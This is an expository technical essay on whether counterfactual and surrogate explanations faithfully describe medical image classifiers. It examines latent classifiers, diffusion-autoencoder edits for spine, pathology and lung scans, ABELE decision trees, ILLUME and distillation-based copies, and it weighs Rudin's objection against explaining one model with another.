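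### Is it better to deploy the model that can be explained?

The main argument for this arrangement is that it has no surrogate classifier that could disagree with the diagnostic model and undermine the explanation. A developer who finds that the diagnostic model relies on the wrong vertebra can retrain it directly. One autoencoder can also serve several diagnoses, each with its own small classifier.

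The argument supports using the latent classifier, but the findings about the neighbouring vertebra and the lung are still evidence only about classifiers trained on semantic codes. DenseNet121 might ignore both regions, which would help explain its higher accuracy. Testing this would require running DenseNet121 on the edited scans or training a latent classifier to copy it. The edited scans also can't show whether better explanations are worth missing some fractures that DenseNet121 would catch, so a hospital has to decide that itself.

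Even without a surrogate, the explanation still depends on the decoder. A doctor sees an image decoded from the edited semantic code and the original noise code, but the classifier receives only the semantic code. If the noise code contains traces of a fracture line, the line may remain in a scan whose semantic code the classifier scores as healthy. Decoding the edited code with several noise patterns would help separate what comes from each code, though the resulting images would no longer match the original scan in detail.

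Atad and colleagues do not report how the system diagnoses an edited scan after re-encoding it. Haselhoff and colleagues report this check for the GdVAE, their classifier trained jointly with its autoencoder. They requested counterfactuals with probabilities from 5% to 95%, decoded them, and ran the classifier on the resulting images. With their Mahalanobis method, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the requested and actual probability was about 9 percentage points for handwritten zeros and ones and 19 for smiling faces, even though the training loss penalises re-encoding error. A difference of 19 points can easily change the decision for an image near the boundary.

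Training the classifier and autoencoder together can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the GdVAE was 65.1% accurate, compared with 69.0% for a similar autoencoder with a separate, less transparent classifier. With more varied training images, the GdVAE reached 76.8%, so how the model is trained can affect accuracy more than the choice between these two designs.

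### Tumour slides: separating stain from structure

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to microscope slides of tumours and tested the results more thoroughly. Its system, MoPaDi, cuts each slide into small tiles and encodes each tile as 512 numbers. When every tile has a label, a linear classifier is enough. When only the patient has a label, which is often the case, a small transformer network combines the codes of many tiles. This network is nonlinear, so MoPaDi moves a tile's code along the gradient of the network's score for the target class.

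One task was to recognise colorectal tumours with high microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that pathologists can't read directly from a slide. Many counterfactuals changed colour, which suggested that the classifier might respond to differences in staining between hospitals. To check, the researchers made two hybrids of each original and its counterfactual. One had the original's tissue structure and the counterfactual's stain, and the other had the counterfactual's structure and the original's stain.

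Suppose the classifier's raw scores are −2 for the original, −1 with only the new stain, 4 with only the new structure, and 7 with both. The new stain raises the score by 1 with the original structure and by 3 with the new one, so its share is the average, 2. The new structure raises the score by 6 with the original stain and by 8 with the new one, so its share is 7. The two shares add up to the total change of 9.

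In 108 patients, edits towards high instability raised the raw score by a median of 8.9. The median contribution was 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. All these scores come from re-encoding the finished images, so the effect persists after the step that Atad and colleagues did not test.

This is much better evidence than a picture in which both features change, but it measures only the stain change that the edit made. A classifier could be very sensitive to stain and still get a small stain share because the edit barely altered the colour. Replacing the stain on real slides with another hospital's stain would measure the sensitivity directly. The researchers also acknowledge that their method may not separate stain from structure perfectly.

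To test whether other models respond to the same edits, they then trained three classifiers on features from UNI2, Virchow2 and CONCH, large networks for pathology images, and ran them on the counterfactuals. In all three, the probability of the target class moved in the intended direction, which would be unlikely if the edits exploited only a quirk of MoPaDi's encoder. However, the classifiers learned from the same patients and labels, so they could share a shortcut, and a higher probability does not necessarily change the decision.

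Reconstructing an image without editing it also affects other models. For the colorectal slides, the UNI2 features of original and reconstructed tiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction, even though the tiles looked nearly identical. Part of another classifier's response to an edited tile may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than the edit.

MoPaDi's flip rates are less informative than they seem, because the researchers chose the range of edit sizes in preliminary tests by increasing the size until most images flipped. For two types of lung cancer, 98.8% of counterfactuals received the opposite class at one of the larger sizes.

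Pathologists found that many edits matched known differences between the cancers, such as glands appearing or disappearing. They also mistook 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real ones in a blinded test. But some tiles edited to become adenocarcinoma kept features of squamous cell carcinoma. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features. The squamous features could also have come from the noise code, which MoPaDi keeps from the original tile.

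Whether the explained model is worth deploying depends on the task. For microsatellite instability, the classifier had an AUC of only 0.73, and 0.67 on frozen tissue from other patients. The researchers say that classifiers built on large pathology networks do better, so a hospital would have little reason to use this one. They use its counterfactuals mainly to audit what it learned. The lung cancer classifier is a stronger candidate, with an AUC of 0.91, though this fell to 0.77 on frozen tissue.

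### Skin and chest images

*Calibrating Healthcare AI* (Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2020) used much shorter codes for photographs of skin lesions. A VAE reduced each photograph to ten numbers, and a classifier used them to assign it to one of seven diseases with 73.9% accuracy. All the classifiers compared in the paper used these codes, so we don't know how much accuracy was lost relative to an image classifier. Some counterfactuals changed the corners of the photograph as well as the lesion, and the researchers concluded that the classifier relied on the corners. But the decoder may be unable to change the lesion alone, because it has only ten numbers for the whole image.

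A later experiment avoids much of this doubt because the researchers added the shortcut themselves. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, wrote the word "PNEUMONIA" in the top-left corner of every abnormal chest X-ray. They trained an autoencoder to encode each image in the altered dataset as 100 numbers, and then trained a classifier on these codes. The counterfactuals for turning a normal X-ray abnormal changed almost nothing except that corner.

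The abnormal X-rays also showed signs of disease in the lungs, so a decoder that only reproduced correlations would probably have changed the lungs too. The result is good evidence that the classifier relied on the word and that the counterfactuals revealed this reliance. But the case was easy, because the word was large, always in the same place and present in every abnormal training image. An autoencoder is more likely to keep a cue like that than a faint one that appears in only some scans.

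## Local decision trees: explaining a black box from its latent neighbourhood

A hospital that keeps its existing image classifier needs explanations of that classifier, so a latent classifier can only be a surrogate. Matching the image classifier on every possible scan is hard. Many methods therefore fit a new surrogate for each decision, which has to match the original only near one image. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) defines such a local surrogate as the simple model g that minimises

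L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here πₓ is a set of inputs sampled around the image x, L measures how badly g matches the classifier f on them, and Ω is a penalty on complexity.

LIME, one of the best-known methods of this kind, samples by covering parts of the image, which produces pictures unlike real photographs. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced ABELE, which samples latent codes instead and fits a decision tree to them. ABELE needs only the labels that f assigns, so f can be a black box, a classifier whose inner workings nobody can inspect or understand.

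### From one image to a rule

ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which pushes its codes towards a chosen distribution, as a VAE does, but uses a third network, the discriminator, instead of a Kullback–Leibler term. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random samples from that distribution, and the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't distinguish from those samples.

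After encoding the image as z = E(x), ABELE generates codes around z with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm comes from LORE, a method for tabular data that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE starts with copies of the original record, recombines and alters them over ten generations, and keeps those with the highest value of

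(1 if f gives the wanted label) + (1 − distance from the original) − (1 if identical to the original)

One run looks for neighbours with the original label and another for neighbours with a different label, so the final set contains both. Without the second run, nearly all neighbours might share one label, and the tree couldn't learn where the decision changes.

ABELE then discards codes that the discriminator scores below 0.5. This is meant to remove implausible images, but the discriminator scores the code rather than the decoded image, so a code can pass and still decode to an implausible image. The filter may also become less useful as training succeeds, because a discriminator that the encoder fools completely does no better than chance.

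The decoder turns each remaining code z' into an image, and f labels the image. ABELE then trains a decision tree g to predict the labels from the codes. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, and each path through them ends in a label. The path z follows is the rule for the decision. The counter-rules are the paths to other labels on which z fails the fewest tests.

In an example from LORE, a lender refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule for the refusal is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". Four paths in the tree lead to approval. Two require one change each, either an income above 900 or a different job, and the other two require two changes each. LORE returns the first two as counter-rules.

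A rule about the numbers in a latent code is hard for people to interpret, so ABELE generates new codes that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule and decodes them into images, which serve as examples and counterexamples. For a handwritten 9, the examples included digits that resembled a 4 but still had a loop closed at the top. The counterexamples included a digit with a gap at the top of the loop, which was classified as a 4, and one whose lower part was too thin, which was classified as a 7.

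ABELE also produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter. Each pixel's value is the median difference between the original and the examples. Guidotti and colleagues interpret unchanged areas as those that must stay the same for the image to keep its label. But an area may also stay the same because the decoder rarely varies it.

### Learning the black box's answers

The tree is a latent classifier, but unlike those in *Clarity* or the spinal fracture system, it never uses the true labels. One of the black boxes that Guidotti and colleagues explained was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. This forest classified only 46% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A faithful surrogate has to repeat the forest's mistakes, and training on the true labels would penalise it for doing so.

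In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied models that predict numbers and found the same distinction between describing a network and describing its task. Some surrogates that closely matched a neural network predicted the data worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

The tree also only needs to be accurate near z, and ABELE trains it on f's predictions for codes on both sides of the decision boundary. This reduces the risk that a search guided by g ends at codes where g is wrong.

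### What the evaluation measured

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on three datasets, with a random forest and a neural network as black boxes for each. The reconstruction error in the table is the root-mean-square difference in pixel values, which appear to run from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Numbers in code | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy | Reconstruction error, training | Reconstruction error, test |
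|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 4 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 39.80 | 43.64 |
| clothing | 8 | 86.5% | 92.1% | 27.41 | 30.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 46.1% | 92.2% | 20.26 | 45.12 |

On CIFAR-10, the error more than doubles on images outside the autoencoder's training set. The paper does not report how often f gives a reconstruction the same label as the original image.

Fidelity here is the share of neighbouring codes z' for which the tree's label, g(z'), matches the black box's label for the decoded image, f(D(z')). According to the formula, these are the same codes ABELE used to train the tree, and a deep enough tree can fit almost any training set. The measure doesn't include f's decision on the original image.

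ABELE had higher fidelity than LIME for the random forests on all three datasets. For the neural networks, LIME had slightly higher fidelity, although ABELE's varied less from image to image. The two methods build different neighbourhoods, so their scores may not measure agreement on the same kind of image.

To measure stability, the researchers added noise to an image and divided the change in the saliency map by the change in the image. They took the largest ratio among noisy versions close to the original. The table gives averages for the neural networks, and lower values mean more stable maps. The gradient method marks the pixels that f's score is most sensitive to, and occlusion covers parts of the image to see how the score changes.

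| Dataset | ABELE | Gradient | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 0.380 | 0.393 | 0.726 | 1.485 |
| clothing | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.908 | 1.616 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 0.468 | 0.957 | 1.898 |

ABELE was three to four times as stable as LIME and about as stable as the gradient method. Guidotti and colleagues credit the autoencoder, since autoencoders can also remove noise from images. That makes the result harder to interpret, because an explanation that filters out noise will be stable even if f responds to the noise. Results were similar in a test that compared real images with the same label instead of adding noise.

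To test relevance, the researchers covered the pixels that each saliency map ranked lowest and counted how often f's decision stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, ABELE did best with black, grey and white coverings. On digits, it was among the best with grey or white but did poorly with black. The result therefore depends partly on how f responds to the covering.

The researchers also used the generated images to train a classifier that gives each new image the label of its nearest example. With one to four examples, it was more accurate than the same classifier trained on real images chosen by two standard selection methods. This shows that the generated images represent their classes well, but they could do so without explaining f.

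### Agreement nearby and agreement on the image itself

Guidotti and colleagues had measured the missing quantity, which they called the hit rate, in their tests of LORE. It is the share of explained records on which the tree and the black box give the same label. For criminal defendants, the trees had a fidelity of 0.992 (as an F1 score) but a hit rate of 0.942. For credit applicants, the figures were 0.988 and 0.925, so for about one applicant in 13, the tree gave a rule for a decision the black box hadn't made.

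The counterfactuals were much less reliable. Averaged over all datasets and black boxes, fidelity was 0.993, but the black box agreed with the tree on only 58.8% of the counterfactual records built from the counter-rules. LORE changes a record just enough to satisfy the counter-rule, for example by raising the income to slightly above 900. The changed record is then so close to the tree's boundary that a small error in the threshold can make it fail. ABELE's images may do better because they don't have to be so close to the boundary, but its evaluation has no equivalent figure.

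Burger's experiment with logistic surrogates suggests one reason why high average fidelity can hide such failures. Errors were larger close to the explained point than in the whole neighbourhood, but only 4.3% of the sampled neighbours were that close, so these errors hardly affected the average. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Burger recommends scoring the surrogate at the explained input as well as over the neighbourhood. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) still measures fidelity as an average over 50,000 synthetic samples around the input.

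High agreement with the black box also doesn't determine which features appear in the explanation. In another of Burger's experiments, on census records, drawing a second neighbourhood from the same pool changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling all the features raised this to 20.4%, while average disagreement hardly changed.

### What the decoder never draws

In ABELE, "nearby" means having similar codes, and an encoder can change which images are neighbours, as in the two-pixel example. ABELE queries f only on decoded images while building the neighbourhood. If the decoder never produces some feature, the tree can't learn how f responds to it, and fidelity doesn't fall as a result. In the extreme case where the decoder produces the same image for every code, f would always give the same label, and a tree with no tests would have 100% fidelity.

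Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) applied ABELE to skin lesions in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*. With standard training, their adversarial autoencoder suffered from mode collapse, producing only a small variety of images. They mostly fixed this by training on gradually larger images and penalising batches of images that were too similar. The reconstruction error still ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest, so the explanations may be least reliable for the diseases with the fewest images.

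In one of their explanations, the black box had classified a lesion as an ordinary mole. Among the 100 neighbours, it classified 41 as moles, 26 as benign keratosis, 18 as basal cell carcinoma, 11 as dermatofibroma and 4 as actinic keratosis. It classified none as melanoma, although melanoma is one of the eight classes. The tree therefore couldn't contain a counter-rule for how the lesion would have to change to be classified as melanoma, which is probably what a doctor would most want to know. Perhaps the lesion wasn't close to anything the black box would classify as melanoma, or perhaps the decoder produced no convincing melanomas near this code, but we can't tell which from the neighbourhood alone.

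In a later paper, *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024) write that ABELE depends heavily on the quality of its autoencoder. Their survey of experts, novices and laypeople found that the explanations increased trust in the classifier. But people can trust an explanation whether or not it matches what the classifier does.

### A tree that is 95% right and wrong about the patient

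In an invented example, a black box classifies a vertebra as fractured if its height is below 70% of normal or if its upper surface has a dent. The patient's vertebra has 90% of normal height and a dent, so the black box classifies it as fractured. We sample 200 latent codes at random around the patient's code. The decoder draws the dent only for codes very close to the patient's, so few samples have it. The tree is limited to one test, and the best choice is whether the height is below 70%.

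| Decoded vertebra | Number | Black box | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| height below 70%, no dent | 90 | fractured | fractured |
| height above 70%, no dent | 100 | healthy | healthy |
| height above 70%, dent | 10 | fractured | healthy |

The tree agrees with the black box on 190 of 200 neighbours (95%), but it classifies the patient's vertebra as healthy and returns the rule "healthy because the height is above 70%". Under the counter-rule, a height below 70% would change the classification to fractured, but the black box already classifies the vertebra as fractured.

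A second test, for the dent, would fix this tree. LORE's genetic algorithm would also help, because it favours neighbours close to the original.

Suppose the patient has a hairline crack instead of a dent. The black box responds to the crack, but the decoder never reproduces it. All 200 decoded vertebrae are free of cracks, so the single test on height matches the black box every time and fidelity rises to 100%. The tree is still wrong about the patient, and neither more samples nor a deeper tree would help. To find the error, someone has to compare the tree's label with the black box's label for the original scan. Running the black box on the reconstruction wouldn't reveal it, because the crack is missing there too.

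### ILLUME's check and the explanation it borrows

*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to evaluate ILLUME, a method for tabular data. It counts an explanation as valid only if g(z) = f(x), that is, if the surrogate and the black box give the explained record the same label. The same check would catch both errors in the vertebra example. ILLUME fits one surrogate to the codes of a whole dataset instead of a new one for each record, and it has no decoder, so f always receives the original record.

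When the check fails, ILLUME keeps the record's code but uses another record's explanation. It finds the nearest code in the dataset for which the surrogate and the black box both predict the label that the black box gave the original record. Piaggesi and colleagues call the result "perfect fidelity". They argue that this explanation should be close to the right one because ILLUME trains its encoder to treat nearby records similarly.

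That is reasonable if the surrogate narrowly missed the boundary, but less so if it ignores the feature that decided the case. For the dented vertebra, the nearest neighbour that both models classify as fractured is a collapsed one, whose rule is "fractured because the height is below 70%". The label is now correct, but the rule is false for the dented vertebra, which has 90% of normal height.

ILLUME may often have to explain a record with another record's explanation. In tests on synthetic data, its logistic surrogate matched the black box on 87.6% of records with four features and on 73.3% with 64 features, most of them irrelevant. It would therefore have to do this for roughly an eighth of the records in the first case and a quarter in the second.

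In these tests, the researchers also knew the correct feature weights, because they had built the black boxes themselves. The cosine similarity between ILLUME's weights and the correct ones was 0.588 with four features and 0.077 with 64. For LIME, it was 0.420 and 0.054. An explanation can therefore pass the label check and still be wrong about which features matter.

For images, it may be safer to withhold the rule when the check fails than to borrow one. A developer could then sample more codes close to the original and fit a new tree, which would probably correct the rule for the dent. The developer would need a different autoencoder for the crack.

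## Lung scans: a latent classifier trained to copy an image classifier

A single latent classifier can be trained to copy the image classifier on all images, whereas ABELE fits a new surrogate for each one. The training can use the image classifier's scores or internal features as well as its labels. Fang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a copy in *DiffExplainer*, for a network that predicts from CT scans whether a patient with fibrotic lung disease, which scars the lungs, will die within a year. The copy determines how to edit a scan, and the original network then scores the edited scan.

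### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or features of another, the teacher. The usual loss, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write it, is

α · (loss on the true labels) − (1 − α) · τ² · Σ pⱼ log qⱼ

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class j, computed after dividing their raw scores by a temperature τ. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the student can learn more from how the teacher ranks the less likely classes. For example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 4. If α is 0, the student learns only to copy the teacher, without using the true labels.

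A student can also learn to match the teacher's internal features. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) warns that this works well only if the features carry information that transfers to the student, and not artifacts of the teacher. That warning applies when the goal is an accurate student, but a surrogate used for explanation should copy the artifacts too, just as ABELE's tree has to repeat the black box's mistakes.

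Some students are smoothed copies that still take images as input. The student in DiffExplainer takes latent codes.

### From the network's features to an edited scan

The teacher is a DenseNet121 that takes four slices of a patient's CT scan. Its last layer turns 1,024 features into a raw score for death and another for survival. A diffusion autoencoder, the design that Atad and colleagues used for the spine, encodes each slice as 512 numbers. DiffExplainer combines the four codes into one vector q.

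The student has two linear layers. The first estimates the DenseNet's 1,024 features from q, and training minimises the absolute difference between the estimates and the real features. The second is an exact copy of the DenseNet's last layer, which stays fixed. If v contains that layer's weights for death, the student's death score is

g(q) = v·(Bq + b) + c

Training determines B and b, while c comes from the DenseNet. The gradient of this score with respect to q gives the edit:

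q' = q + α · Bᵀv

Here α is the size of the step, and a negative α lowers the death score. The decoder turns q' into edited slices, and the DenseNet scores them. Because the gradient comes from the student, it doesn't have to pass through the decoder's many denoising steps.

Fang and colleagues describe no nonlinear step between the two layers. If there is none, the gradient is Bᵀv, which doesn't depend on q, so every patient's code moves in the same direction. The edits can still look different between patients, because the decoder renders the same change differently in different lungs. But the student can't represent a rule such as "scarring matters only if the airways are also widened", which the DenseNet could have learned.

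Training this student requires access to the DenseNet's features and last-layer weights, although the paper calls the DenseNet a black box. ABELE's trees can be trained without that access.

### How closely the student matches

The researchers trained the DenseNet, the student and the autoencoder on the same cohort, in which 27 patients had died within a year and 704 had survived. They tested the student on a second cohort from Australian hospitals, with 43 deaths and 458 survivors, and measured how well it reproduced the DenseNet's predictions. The AUC was 0.99, accuracy was 0.96 and the F1 score was 0.93. The student reproduced 91% of the DenseNet's death predictions and 98% of its survival predictions.

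The paper gives only these rates, but for 501 patients they fit approximately the following counts:

| | DenseNet predicts death | DenseNet predicts survival |
|---|---|---|
| student predicts death | 132 | 7 |
| student predicts survival | 13 | 349 |

So the DenseNet predicted death for about 145 patients (29%), but only 43 died, which means at least 100 of those predictions were wrong. A faithful explanation of this network could help show why it predicts so many deaths. But Fang and colleagues also hope the method will reveal new biomarkers, and a feature that raises this network's death score is weak evidence about what kills patients.

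The latent classifier agrees with the DenseNet on 96% of patients, well above the 71% that a model always predicting survival would reach. The two models' probabilities match less well, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.17. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is the divergence when the DenseNet gives a probability of 50% and the latent classifier gives 77%. The average could come from small gaps for many patients or large gaps for a few.

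Training on squared feature error, or on the DenseNet's output probabilities instead of its features, gave almost the same agreement. One likely reason is that the DenseNet's decision depends only on the difference between its two scores, which is a single weighted sum of the 1,024 features. A student can get the features wrong in many ways that leave this sum unchanged, so good agreement on decisions doesn't show that it has recovered the features.

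The reconstructions were close to the original scans. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio was 35.28 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 1.7% of the full brightness range. Their structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and texture, was 0.99 out of 1. But much of the detail in the reconstructions comes from the noise code, which the student never receives.

### A death score that rises without a flip

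The paper's main example is a scan on which the DenseNet was undecided. Its scores for the edited versions were:

| Scan | Death score | Survival score |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| reconstruction | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| edited, α = 10 | 0.67 | −0.24 |
| edited, α = 15 | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| edited, α = 20 | 0.88 | −0.33 |
| edited, α = 30 | 0.90 | −0.34 |

These raw scores correspond to a rise in the predicted probability of death from 56% to 78%. The DenseNet already predicted death for the original scan, so this edit strengthens the prediction without flipping it. The edit in the other direction produces a counterfactual, because at α = −10 the survival score (0.42) is higher than the death score (−0.08).

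Reconstruction alone reduced the lead of death over survival by more than a third, from 0.23 to 0.14.

The table also shows that a linear student cannot match the DenseNet along this whole path. A linear student's score must rise by the same amount for every unit of α, but the DenseNet's death score rises by 0.43 over the first ten units and by 0.02 over the last ten. At least one end of the path must therefore have a large surrogate disagreement, however well the models agree on unedited scans.

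In the supplement, Fang and colleagues show nine more edits, including some of scans on which the DenseNet was confident. Eight flip its decision. The ninth, of the scan with the strongest prediction of survival, only reduced the survival score's lead over the death score from 2.86 to 0.18. One scan seems to appear in both the paper and the supplement, but the death score for the same edit is −0.39 in the paper and −0.25 in the supplement, so some printed values may be wrong.

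Eight out of nine is encouraging, but Fang and colleagues chose the cases, and they give no flip rate for the 501 test patients. Their criterion requires only that the DenseNet's score move in the intended direction, which is weaker than requiring a flip. They had no clinical evaluation of the edits when the paper appeared. Two reviewers asked for more evaluation, and the researchers replied that they had begun working on a clinical one with lung specialists.

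### What 96% agreement is worth

Distilled students often match their teachers less closely than people assume. Stanton and colleagues trained students to copy teachers with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. Agreement between student and teacher exceeded 99% on handwritten digits, with hundreds of thousands of extra images, but stayed below 80% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many training recipes.

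They traced much of the problem to optimisation. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images, and training it more than sixteen times as long raised this to 83%. A student whose initial weights were partway to the teacher's reached nearly 100%, so a matching solution existed but ordinary training didn't find it. DiffExplainer's 96% can't be compared directly with the 86%, because its student is linear, which makes optimisation easier, and its task has two classes instead of 100.

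Stanton and colleagues also added a control for the agreement that any two accurate models share, which is more important for DiffExplainer. They distilled a second student from an independently trained teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed almost as much as the first teacher's own student did. DiffExplainer doesn't include the equivalent control for lung scans, which would be to train a second DenseNet on the same patients, distill it in the same way and compare its student with the first DenseNet. If that agreement were also about 96%, the figure would mostly reflect what any classifier learns from these patients.

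Later work confirms that agreement, accuracy and shared features do not always go together. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement always fell short of 100%, even when the student had the teacher's architecture. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation can improve language models' answers while their reasoning still differs from the teacher's.

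There is better evidence that students inherit some features. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared 20 large teachers, 20 small students and 20 small networks trained without a teacher, all on CIFAR-100. They took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's final features and grouped those that were correlated across networks. Students shared 170 groups with the teachers, while the networks trained alone shared 96. Students also used 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59, while the networks trained alone used 71.

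So distillation does more than copy labels. But this method matches features by correlation, so it could group a tumour detector with a stain detector if tumours and stains always occur together in the data. The evidence also comes from students that could learn their own features from pixels, whereas the DiffExplainer student can only recombine what a frozen encoder has kept.

In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) computed heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction and compared the student's heatmap with the teacher's, patch by patch. For classifying wading birds, students trained only on the teacher's outputs had noticeably different heatmaps from the teacher's. In some images, these students made little use of the head and beak, which the teacher relied on.

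Their remedy, SubDistill, uses explanation methods to guide the distillation. At several layers, it finds the directions in the teacher's features that most affect the margin between the two most likely classes. The student has to match the teacher along those directions and may rotate its features to do so, but not stretch them. With the smallest pair of networks, accuracy on wading birds rose from 90.8% to 93.6%, compared with 98.0% for the teacher, and the heatmaps became more similar to the teacher's. The advantage in heatmaps was larger when the student had less training data.

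This suggests that DiffExplainer might be improved by not weighting all 1,024 features equally, since the decision uses only one combination of them. That would be only a partial fix, because two models can rely on the same patch but use different information from it.

### Rudin's objection and a reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining one model with another. If an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. A perfectly faithful explanation model would make the original unnecessary.

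The two models disagree on about 20 of the 501 lung-scan patients. The objection is weaker than it sounds here, because anyone with access to both models can find those patients by comparing predictions. Differences are harder to find among the remaining patients, where the models may predict the same label for different reasons.

Rudin considers this the more important problem. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions using race. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then summarise the predictions accurately but misdescribe how the first model made them. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial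 tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

DiffExplainer has a safeguard that ProPublica's analysis lacked. It uses the student only to generate edits and then scores the edited scans with the DenseNet, so the measured change doesn't depend on the student's score. An error in the student usually produces an edit that fails or is larger than necessary, which the researchers can see and discard.

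This reply convinces me that the DenseNet would score the edited scan differently. It doesn't show that the visible changes are what the DenseNet bases its score on, because the student still determines which edits are shown.

Suppose the DenseNet responds to both scarring and widened airways, but the student has learned only about scarring. Every proposed edit then changes the scarring and passes the DenseNet's check. A doctor who studies these edits would not learn that the DenseNet also responds to widened airways. The check removes false positives, but it can't find features the student has missed. It also can't separate the changes that the DenseNet uses from other changes that the decoder makes alongside them.

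When a reviewer of DiffExplainer raised Rudin's paper, Fang and colleagues replied that interpretable models can be less accurate and that explaining deep networks may uncover features people have overlooked. Results from some of the same researchers weaken the point about accuracy. In *Decoding Decision Reasoning* (2024), Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a linear latent classifier directly on the outcomes of 566 COVID-19 inpatients, without a teacher model. It predicted death within ten days with an AUC of 0.79, the same as a DenseNet121. The DiffExplainer paper includes no such comparison for fibrotic lung disease, so we don't know whether the hospital would need the DenseNet.

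### A copy trained around a single image

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, show that a copy need not closely match the image classifier for its edits to succeed. Their copy, which they call a proxy, is a small nonlinear network that takes the 512-number code from a diffusion autoencoder as input. One output predicts the image classifier's score, and the other predicts how different the edited image looks from the original.

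To train the proxy, the researchers add random changes to the code of one source image, decode each altered code with the original noise code, and run the image classifier on the decoded images. The proxy learns to predict the classifier's scores from the altered codes. This requires no true labels and, unlike training the DiffExplainer student, no access to the classifier's features or weights. In their tests, about 8,000 altered versions of the source image were enough, and 1,000 worked almost as well.

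The gradient of the trained proxy gives one direction in the latent space. For each new image, the method tries 128 step sizes along that direction, decodes each result, and keeps the image that best combines a changed score with a similar appearance to the original. The real classifier computes the scores.

| Images | Decision | Flip rate of the real classifier |
|---|---|---|
| faces (CelebA-HQ) | age | 96.0% |
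| faces (CelebA-HQ) | smile | 97.5% |
| chest X-rays (CheXpert) | lung opacity | 91.4% |
| chest X-rays (CheXpert) | pleural effusion | 91.1% |
| chest X-rays (CheXpert) | lung lesion | 74.7% |

These rates support the reply to Rudin. The proxy learned only about the area around one image, so there is no reason to expect accurate scores from it for other people's faces, yet its direction works on nearly all of them. A high flip rate is therefore not evidence that a surrogate is faithful.

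It also doesn't identify the features the classifier uses. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the age experiment with five different source images. The flip rate averaged 96.4% and hardly varied, but the directions changed the skin, eyes and chin in different ways, so each set of edits would suggest a somewhat different explanation of the same classifier. For one lung condition, atelectasis, a direction based on the proxy's curvature flipped 99.2% of decisions, while the gradient direction flipped 78.3%, so the proxy's gradient isn't always the best direction for flipping decisions.

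### Four standards for a shared explanation

Before using one model's explanation for another, we can ask for four kinds of evidence, each harder to obtain than the one before:

| Standard | What to measure | DiffExplainer | Global Counterfactual Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal labels on data | how often both models give an original image the same label | 96% | not reported |
| equal scores nearby | g(z') − f(D(z')) for edited codes | not reported | training target, but only around the source image |
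| counterfactuals that flip both | both models' decisions before and after the edit | original flips in 8 of 9 extra cases; student not reported | original flips at the rates above; proxy not reported |
| equal response to single-feature changes | both models' scores when one feature changes alone | not tested | not tested |

An edit can flip both models' predictions even when their scores differ widely, so passing the harder standard doesn't guarantee passing the easier one. In the two-pixel example with the lossy encoder, every counterfactual flipped both classifiers' predictions relative to the reconstruction, but the classifiers disagreed on 10% of the original images and shared no features.

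Before anyone can use the student's counterfactuals without running the DenseNet each time, they have to show that the two models' scores stay close along the edits and that both models' predictions usually flip. Showing that both models rely on the same features requires changing one feature at a time. In Rudin's example of race and criminal history, the two models could give the same labels but would fail this second test.

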